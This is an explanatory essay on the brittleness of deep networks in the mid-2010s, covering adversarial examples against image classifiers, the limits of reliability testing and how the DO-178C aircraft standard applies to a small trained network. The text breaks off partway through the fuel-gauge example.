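# The brittleness of deep learning in the mid-2010s and the first industrial demand for neural-network verification

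## How a learned model differs from programmed software

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data. Neural-network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that such a program does what its makers require for every input in a stated set. The field was very small until the mid-2010s. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only tiny networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

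Interest in verifying neural networks grew around 2015 and 2016. By then, deep networks (networks with many layers) had matched or surpassed older methods on several benchmarks, and researchers had also found that changes too small for a person to notice could make them fail. Makers of aircraft, cars and trains wanted to use these networks, but their safety standards were designed for software that people write from stated requirements. The industrial demand is less well documented than the technical failures because companies mostly published their work later, and dated records of the first requests from Boeing, Bosch or Siemens to research groups are hard to find.

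### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a graph of nodes, or neurons, each of which does a small calculation and passes the result on. The opening example in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has one node that computes 2x + 1 and a second that applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x). An input of 3 gives 7. An input of −2 gives −3 at the first node, which the ReLU turns into 0.

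A feed-forward network stacks such nodes in layers, and values move one way only, from the input through the hidden layers to the output. Each hidden node multiplies the values from the layer before by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the ReLU to the sum. Katz and colleagues use a running example with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. Weights of +1 and −1 reproduce the behaviour they describe:

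- first neuron: a = max(0, x)
- second neuron: b = max(0, −x)
- output: y = a − b

For x = 3 the neurons give 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −2 they give 0 and 2, so y = −2. The output always equals the input. A programmer would have written y = x. The network uses four weights instead, and although no single weight expresses the rule, a patient reader can still work it out from all four. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a steering network built at the chip maker NVIDIA that had about 250,000 adjustable numbers.

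Training, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Suppose the weight w from the second neuron to the output starts at +1, when it should be −1. For an input of −2, the network then returns 2 instead of −2. The squared error on this example is (2w + 2)², and its slope at w = 1 is 16. A training step moves w against the slope by a tenth of that amount, to −0.6, which changes the output to −1.2. Another step takes w to −0.92 and the output to −1.84. Real training adjusts every weight at once, over many examples. At NVIDIA, each example was a camera frame, the right answer was the human driver's steering, and the training program adjusted the weights to bring the network's command closer to the driver's.

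Developers check whether the result generalises by measuring test accuracy, the share of held-back examples that the trained network gets right. This measure can mislead. If every training example for the small network has a positive x, the second neuron always outputs 0, the slope for w is 0, and w stays at +1. The network is then correct on all new positive inputs but returns +2 for an input of −2. Bojarski and colleagues encoded left turns as negative numbers and right turns as positive ones, so a steering network with this flaw would pass a test on right-hand bends perfectly and still turn right on a left-hand bend.

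The team faced a milder version of the problem. Good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of returning to it, and a car steered by a network trained only on such recordings would slowly drift off the road. Because the team had foreseen this gap, they could add artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

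### Fixed and adaptive networks

The networks discussed so far have weights that are frozen after training, so the same input always gives the same output. An adaptive network keeps changing its weights in operation. An adaptive controller might help an aircraft cope with a damaged wing or a failing engine. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, noted that adaptive systems already worked in industrial plant control and missile guidance, but that civil aviation had not used them. Safety assurance in civil aviation assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, and a system that learns as it runs undermines that assumption.

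Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, identified two problems with certifying adaptive systems. Engineers normally check a controller's stability against a model of the aircraft, but an adaptive system learns that model in flight. Its software is also no longer a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. A fixed network avoids both problems, so it is easier to certify, but still difficult.

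### Why industry was interested by 2015

Much of the enthusiasm came from the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, then ran them on a test set whose labels the organisers kept hidden. The usual score is top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is missing from the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, gives the winning error in 2011 as 25.8%. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a deep network with 60 million parameters and scored 16.4%, while the runner-up, using older methods, scored 26.2%. A year later most entrants used deep networks, and the winner reached 11.7%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 6.7% for the 2014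 winner. He, Zhang and colleagues won the 2015 contest with 3.57%, as reported in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

Russakovsky and colleagues had put human error at 5.1%, based on a sample of 1,500 images, so people soon called these figures "superhuman". *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits the 2015 winner with first beating the human score, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015. It also cautioned that a better score on this dataset does not mean that machine vision beats human vision at recognising objects in general, a caveat that people tended to drop.

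Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that was tiny by later standards, steered a car on public roads in 1989. Data and computing power had grown greatly by the mid-2010s. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving*, Huval, Wang and colleagues (2015) explained that deep learning was commercially appealing because cameras cost a fraction of what laser scanners and radar do, and because older computer vision needed too much hand engineering and special-case handling for anyone to expect it to scale to every road situation. They trained a network to find cars and lane markings on motorways around San Francisco, fast enough for real-time use.

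Learned software can fail even when no programmer has made a mistake in the usual sense. When two cars appeared in the same view, the original detector tended to place a box midway between them, because the midpoint minimised the expected error that its training penalised. A later stage of the program could then conclude that a third car was there, and a driver-assistance system might brake for it. The training had optimised what it was set to optimise, and the developers had to change both the detector and the error measure.

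A year later NVIDIA's network, trained on about 72 hours of driving, steered a test car for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In their conclusion, Bojarski and colleagues listed further work, including the need "to find methods to verify the robustness" of the network. That one line is evidence that people inside a company saw the need at the time, but it falls short of a request to a verification group.

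### How safety-critical software gets approved

Developers of automatic emergency braking begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how much harm would follow. For example, the car might fail to brake for an obstacle, or brake hard on an empty motorway. The harm determines an integrity level, which sets how rigorous all later work must be. Engineers then derive requirements, such as "command full braking within 0.2 seconds when the radar shows a stationary object inside the stopping distance" (an invented example). They divide the job among modules, programmers write the code, testers check it against each requirement, and people who did not write the code review all the work. Documented links connect every requirement to its code and tests in both directions, which engineers call traceability. The aircraft standard DO-178C and the car standard ISO 26262 are built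 around this kind of sequence.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) write in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that programmers write the rules that govern ordinary software, whereas machine learning infers the rules from data, so a specification (the precise statement of what the system must do) has to cover the data and the learning process as well. In a learned model, no line of code implements the 0.2-second requirement. Bojarski and colleagues could not say which parts of their network recognised the road and which controlled the steering.

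Once training stops, a fixed neural network's response to every possible input is settled, just as it is for ordinary code, so one can in principle prove things about it. The network differs from ordinary code in that no person chose that response and can defend it to a reviewer. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) instead argues that the difference is one of timing, since a designer of conventional braking software decides beforehand how the car will respond, while an AI system's response is determined during use, after testing has finished. This seems slightly off for a fixed network, whose responses do not change after training.

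Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Testing the two-neuron network at 3, −2 and 0.5 shows how it behaves only at those three points. Formal verification is a proof covering every input in a stated set, and here the proof takes two cases. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = x again. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but they don't show whether "output equals input" was the right requirement. Proofs for larger networks can also take much more computation, because each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. Certification is written assurance from an outside body that a product meets specified requirements, and both tests and proofs can serve as evidence for it. Tambon and colleagues found that, as of 2021, no certification method in this sense existed for machine-learning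 software.

### What testing can establish

Showing by further testing that a system has a low failure rate takes a large number of failure-free hours. Suppose a system fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it survives n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n hours without failure would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who reported no complications. By this rule, a hundred operations without a complication are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

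The target for the most critical aircraft functions is roughly one failure in a billion hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives three billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand machines would need 342 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that the hours are independent, since a thousand hours on the same sunny road provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones.

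Long before deep learning, Butler and Finelli at NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not feasibly measure whether software was reliable enough for life-critical use. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a tester should expect to wait over 1.1 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114,155 years with ten.

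They also considered two ways around this problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, six bug fixes cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. On that trend, the program would meet the target only after 23 bugs were fixed, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, but it is much harder for a flight controller, which receives ten or more a second. A person or a program must also judge whether each answer is correct.

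All of this applies to hand-written software too. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims about software reliability can be scientifically justified, and Lohn points out that DO-178C does not put a number on software errors as engineers do for hardware. Hand-written software still gets approved because reviewers can read the requirements, the design and the code as well as the test results. A learned model removes most of that other evidence, so the case for it has to rest mainly on test statistics, which would not be enough for ordinary programs either. A proof might fill this gap.

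### Average accuracy and brittleness

The accuracy figures that made deep learning famous fall far short of these targets. Lohn calculated that a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even aviation's lowest graded level, one failure in a thousand hours. A classifier with the 2015 ImageNet winner's error rate would make nearly 1,300 mistakes an hour at that speed. The comparison is a little unfair, since a wrong label seldom causes an accident and engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, but the gap is several orders of magnitude.

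A second problem, which better accuracy would not remove, is that a test set measures how often a model errs on inputs drawn from the same pool as its training data. Every image counts equally, so rare situations barely affect the average. The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an average error of 4.94% but an error of 49% on letter openers. A safety engineer needs to know whether any input in a given region can lead to harm. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems* gives the aviation example of whether an aircraft could approach from the right without the collision-avoidance system raising an alert. One such input shows that it could, however good the average, and even a million successful simulations cannot rule it out unless they cover every input in the region.

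The pattern behind this worry is usually called brittleness, meaning that a system performs well on inputs like its training data but fails abruptly under small or unfamiliar changes. Authors use the term differently. Lohn takes it to mean that a system works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them, and he doubts that either part describes deep networks. He argues that they fail far too often within those bounds for critical use, and in his experiments their performance declined gradually outside them, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans.

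Katz and colleagues focused on a narrower problem, the wrong outputs that slight changes to an input can cause. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to produce an error. It can differ by only a few barely visible pixel changes from a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Such errors are compatible with the gradual decline Lohn describes, because that decline is an average over inputs as they drift away from the training data.

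## Image classifiers misled by small changes, 2013 to 2016

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues from Google, New York University and two other institutions published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the first systematic search for adversarial examples in deep networks. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. The exact answer is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until they had the smallest change that worked.

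Their best-known result concerns AlexNet, the Toronto team's network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet labelled a set of photographs correctly, but after the alteration it labelled every one an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The group chose the examples at random rather than picking the most striking ones.

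They took most of their measurements on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. One network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64%. The direction of a change to the images mattered far more than its size. An average change of 0.058 per pixel in the right direction made the network misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images. In one test, about half the digits were still classified correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them.

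Images altered to fool one network also fooled others. The group split MNIST into two halves and trained a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool the first, compared with about 2% of clean digits. When the group enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker might therefore be able to fool a network without access to it, by building a substitute and altering images to fool that.

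The paper also contains an early attempt to guarantee that small changes cannot alter a network's label. For each layer of AlexNet, the group computed the largest factor by which that layer could stretch a change in its input. If the factors of all the layers multiply to 5, and the winning label leads the runner-up by 10 points in the network's raw scores, a change of length r can move each score by at most 5r, so no change shorter than 1 can alter the label. AlexNet's eight factors ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, leaving out its normalisation steps. With the same 10-point lead, the guarantee then covers only changes shorter than about 0.000006. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that small factors would rule out adversarial examples, although large ones do not prove that they exist.

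### Why tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) began their explanation with the weighted sum inside a single neuron. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights of 2, −1 and 3, and an attacker can change each input by at most e = 0.1. The attacker raises the sum the most by increasing the first and third inputs and decreasing the second, whose weight is negative. The sum then rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. In general, the largest possible shift is e times the sum of the absolute weights, or e × m × n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m.

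The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than e. With 1,000 inputs, weights of +0.5 or −0.5, and e = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 500 = 5. This would raise a neuron's sum from −2 to 3, so its ReLU would output 3 instead of 0. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input is equally likely to go up or down, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 0.16, which is about 32 times smaller. For the colour images that ImageNet networks take in, which have more than 100,000 input values, the ratio exceeds 300.

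A deep network computes more than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic should still mislead it, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts, such as ReLUs, to make them easier to train. Their attack uses the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel in place of the weights. Training already computes such slopes for the weights, and carrying the calculation one step further gives them for the pixels. The attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by e in a single step, in the direction that increases the error.

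GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network built at Google, gave a photograph of a panda a different label when the photograph's pixel values were changed by 0.007. That amount corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. The picture became the standard illustration of how small changes can mislead image classifiers.

The published error rates come from simpler images and larger changes. On MNIST, with e = 0.25, a network that normally got about 1% of digits wrong misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A simple classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of them wrong. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range is easy to see, but the researchers defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. In this literature, a "small" change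 can therefore be an invisible one or a visible one that would not mislead a person.

### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the space of possible images. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every test image. They compared this to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to any real number. Others attributed adversarial examples to overfitting or to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

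Goodfellow and colleagues gave evidence against these ideas. When they moved an image further in the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which suggests broad regions of error rather than isolated pockets. Linear classifiers fail in the same way, so non-linearity can't be necessary. Averaging the answers of twelve separately trained networks should have removed the effect of individual quirks, but the average still had an error of 91.1% against an attack on the whole group. Adding random noise to the training images left the error at 86% or more, as expected if random changes mostly cancel.

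The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. When the deep network and the simple linear-style classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. It still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, though, and the team found deeper versions hard to train.

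The success of the fast attack persuaded many readers of the linearity hypothesis, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treated it as supporting evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the hypothesis directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and crossing a boundary between regions switches some neuron on or off. The hypothesis in its original form implies that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was considerably more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random direction. The arithmetic for a single neuron still holds, but it does not seem to fully explain why the attack works on deep networks.

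### High confidence in meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that were unrecognisable to people but that networks classified with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps those the network classifies with the highest confidence. Against a digit classifier with a 0.94% error rate, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static or abstract patterns but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

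The researchers suspected that MNIST was too small a training set, and repeated the experiment on a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs. Evolving each pixel separately worked less well on this network. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 categories had images above 99%. Images evolved with a second encoding, which favours symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. The researchers had hoped that these images would be recognisable. Some contained a feature of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but little else.

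Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise, without any evolution, was enough to fool a network trained on MNIST. They gave the network 10,000 noise images, and it assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence to 98.35% of them. These results suggest that a plan to hand over to a driver or a backup system whenever a learned model's confidence drops could fail just when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

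Retraining helped only the ImageNet classifier. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" category to the training data and evolved new images against the retrained network. After 15 rounds, the digit classifier was as easy to fool as at the start. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the median confidence in the new images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same encoding into the new category, so it had largely learned to spot the image generator's style.

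### Altering a few pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, instead of small changes to every pixel like the attacks above. The attack calculates how each output of the network responds to each input. It then picks the two pixels that together do most to raise the score of the attacker's chosen label while lowering the others, sets both to full brightness, and repeats until the label changes or the attack reaches a limit.

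They ran the attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, once for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attempts. It succeeded in 97.1% of them, and a successful attack altered 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Each attempt took less than a second. Some labels were harder to produce than others. Making another digit pass for a 1 was especially hard, presumably because the attack could only add ink.

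The added specks were visible, so the group asked people in an online study to identify the digits. Participants classified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, about 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed. The changes made the digits slightly harder for people to classify, but much harder for the network.

The paper opens with a hypothetical driverless car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign and fails to stop. The group tested no signs. Nguyen and colleagues had also mentioned driverless cars as a concern. Such passages show that researchers were linking the results to vehicle safety by 2014 and 2015. The passages come from university research, funded in Papernot's case by the US Army Research Laboratory, and they don't mention a request from a vehicle maker.

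### Printed photographs

Until then, attackers had fed altered images directly to the network as files. A camera on a vehicle would blur, resample and recolour the image, which might erase such small changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested this with Inception v3, another of Google's ImageNet networks. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically, and classified the results.

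They compared three attacks. The fast method takes one step. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes each time. The least-likely-class method also takes many steps, but moves towards the label that the network rates least likely, so a dog might become an aeroplane rather than another breed of dog. The figures below show the share of images that the network classified correctly with its first guess. Each row covers 102 randomly chosen images.

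| Attack | Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Altered image as a file | Altered image, photographed | Clean image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

The crude fast attack kept almost all of its effect after printing at the largest setting. The least-likely-class attack was very effective on digital files but lost most of its effect when the images were printed, probably because it relies on a fine arrangement of pixel values. Each row covers only 102 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, and the last row shows no clear effect.

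An attacker can also choose which images to print. When the team printed only images that the classifier had already mislabelled with high confidence after the fast attack, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% at a setting of 16. The team also showed printed images to a phone app that ran a different network, and it mislabelled a washing machine. In tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast rarely undid the attacks, but blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks.

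### The failure of defensive distillation

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy of adding altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained very confident in its remaining mistakes. The test was weak because it used the same fast attack as the training. Kurakin and colleagues found that, with pixel changes limited to 8 out of 255, Inception v3 classified 30.4% of images correctly under the fast attack but none under the least-likely-class attack.

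A second defence, "defensive distillation", appeared to do much better. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

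Defensive distillation modifies the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which converts raw scores into confidences that add up to 1. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Defensive distillation first divides the scores by a constant T, called the temperature, which makes the confidences less extreme. Developers train one network this way and record its confidences on the training images. They then train a second network of the same size to reproduce those confidences at the same T. They set T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

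That same July, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, defeated the defence on MNIST by slightly modifying an existing attack. The modified attack made the network assign the label they had chosen to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks.

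They also worked out why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained with T = 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by T. The sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If an ordinary network's two leading scores are 6 and 1, the runner-up's confidence is about exp(−5), or 0.7%, and a small change to the image shifts it measurably. If the scores are 600 and 100 and T is set back to 1, that confidence is about exp(−500), or 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope also rounds to zero, so attacks that rely on it fail. Dividing the scores by T again, or aiming the attack at the raw scores with a better-chosen objective, restores the slope and exposes the weakness, which distillation had not removed.

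The new attacks also worked on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner reported that they could give an image any label by imperceptibly flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level. Their averages for specific target labels were slightly higher. The largest change to any pixel averaged about one and a half levels for a randomly chosen label and two and a half for the least likely one, compared with about one when any wrong label would do.

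Carlini and Wagner distinguished two ways of measuring robustness, which is the most useful part of their paper for verification. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the network is no more robust than the smallest change that fools it. A proof gives a lower bound, because it shows that no change below a certain size can fool the network. A failed attack gives neither bound. Defensive distillation, for example, had withstood several published attacks but was broken within about eight months of publication. Carlini and Wagner considered proofs sound but much harder to obtain, and noted that all attempts so far had needed approximations. One task of the first verification tools was to prove local robustness, meaning that the decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

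### Failures without an attacker

Ordinary image defects can also reduce accuracy. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four leading image classifiers on pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and two kinds of compression. All of these could cause errors, but blur and noise did the most harm. Dodge and Karam pointed out that developers usually train and test vision systems on high-quality images, which cameras may not produce in practical use.

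Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, followed this up with motion blur, poor focus, noise and combinations of them, and studied retraining on distorted images as a remedy. Motion blur matters especially for vehicles because a moving camera produces it. These distortions are much larger than adversarial changes, and a person can usually see them, but they are much more likely to occur on an ordinary drive.

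A classifier can also be right for the wrong reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. In one experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers tested whether people who saw LIME's explanations would trust the classifier less and understand why it was flawed.

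The researchers planted this flaw, although the story is often retold as if they had stumbled on it in a working system. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of how often networks learn such shortcuts by accident, but it illustrates how such a flaw can go unnoticed when the test pictures share the bias of the training data, as with the steering network tested only on right-hand bends.

### From altered pixels to roads and runways

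An engineer could fairly object that none of the adversarial attacks resembles a hazard on a road or runway, since rain, for example, doesn't adjust each pixel according to the slope of a network's error. Experiments support this objection, because random noise larger than Szegedy's adversarial changes left the digit classifier's training accuracy unchanged. Someone has to compute a harmful change, and it must then still work at different distances and viewing angles, in different lighting, and when captured by a camera.

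The photographs by Kurakin and colleagues answer part of the objection, but accounts of them differ. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the angle and lighting as unconstrained. That overstates the variation, because the team photographed flat pages in normal indoor light with the phone pointing roughly straight at them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) is closer to what the experiment tested. It concluded that the printed examples seemed to work only in limited settings, with the page directly in front of the camera and little variation in distance, angle or light. Carlini and Wagner stretched the evidence when they cited these photographs as a reason to take attacks on self-driving cars seriously, since the experiment did not test road conditions.

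Later attackers accounted for viewing conditions when designing their attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a method by Jan and colleagues that optimises the altered image over many simulated transformations. They tested it on prints photographed at angles from −60 to 60 degrees. The paper also describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that moves the camera along a calculated path so that motion blur causes the error. Researchers at Bosch studied perturbed street scenes.

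*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the 2016 printing test with a newer phone and changes of 2 to 16 levels out of 255. The ordinary attacks failed because printing destroyed their changes, and the network classified the photographs correctly. An attack guided by the network's predictions on the printed and photographed images reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, although it did poorly on the original files. Kurakin and colleagues had expected this kind of improvement and had called their own success rates a lower bound. Deliberate physical attacks are therefore possible under at least some conditions, but the experiment used printed pictures and was not carried out in traffic.

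Adversarial examples provide little evidence of how often accidents will happen. Fog or low sun on a wet runway changes thousands of pixels by far more than these experiments allowed, so a network could pass every small-change test and still fail in fog. Dodge and Karam's results on blur and noise are more direct evidence of failures in everyday conditions, although they too come from benchmark photographs.

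Adversarial examples matter mostly because they limit what can be concluded from testing. A tester who checks a program on one input usually assumes that it behaves similarly on very close inputs. Szegedy and colleagues identified the same assumption in computer vision, where a tiny change to a picture should not alter its label, and found that it fails for deep networks. A correct answer on one image therefore does not guarantee a correct answer on an almost identical one. This is a problem for a manufacturer even if no one attacks the product, because a finite set of tests gives weaker evidence about the inputs between them. A proof of local robustness would restore that evidence for a small region around each test image, but would not cover larger changes such as fog.

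Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, after a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper whose title states its thesis, describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels, much as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. A general result like this cannot show how well a particular, specially defended classifier performs. After the failure of distillation as a defence, a good score against known attacks is also weak evidence that a classifier will withstand the next one.

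## Aircraft software: DO-178C applied to a neural network

Tests of ordinary aircraft software also leave gaps between the inputs tried. DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, addresses these gaps partly by measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, published it in December 2011 to replace DO-178B from 1992. The standard's code checks still work when the code runs a neural network, but they reveal almost nothing about the network's weights.

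DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. At level A, a failure would be catastrophic and cause multiple deaths, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI and ML add complexity to military avionics safety certification*. Failures at levels B, C and D would be hazardous, major and minor respectively, and a failure at level E would not affect safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

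High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Reviewers follow trace links from the requirements down to the code to check that it fulfils every requirement, and from the code back up to find any code that no requirement calls for. Developers must remove any unintended function found this way, as Wilkinson and colleagues explain in their 2016 report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

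### Coverage and the search for unintended functions

Structural coverage adds a check on the tests. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision.

Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing should rise if the wheels carry weight and the thrust levers are at idle, or if the pilot uses a manual switch. This invented decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

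| Test | Weight on wheels | Levers at idle | Manual switch | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, 1 and 3 only in the levers, and 3 and 4 only in the switch. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough.

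Coverage can expose unintended functions because the test cases come from the requirements. Suppose a programmer has left in a debugging line that locks the panels at midnight. No requirement mentions midnight, so no test runs the line, and the coverage tool marks it as unexecuted. Someone then has to determine whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line should not be there. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sums up the aim as showing that software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

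### A trained fuel gauge, objective by objective

Suppose engineers train a small network to turn one sensor reading, scaled from 0 to 1, into the percentage of fuel left in a tank. Its eight hidden neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU. A table stores the network's 25 weights and biases. About ten lines of code loop over the neurons, do the multiplications and additions, and return the result.

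The high-level requirement is simply that the gauge must read within 2 percentage points of the true quantity for every sensor reading in range. The low-level requirements are more awkward, because the only description from which a programmer could write the code is the network's formula and its 25 numbers, which training produced. A reviewer therefore has to compare the accuracy requirement with a table of numbers.

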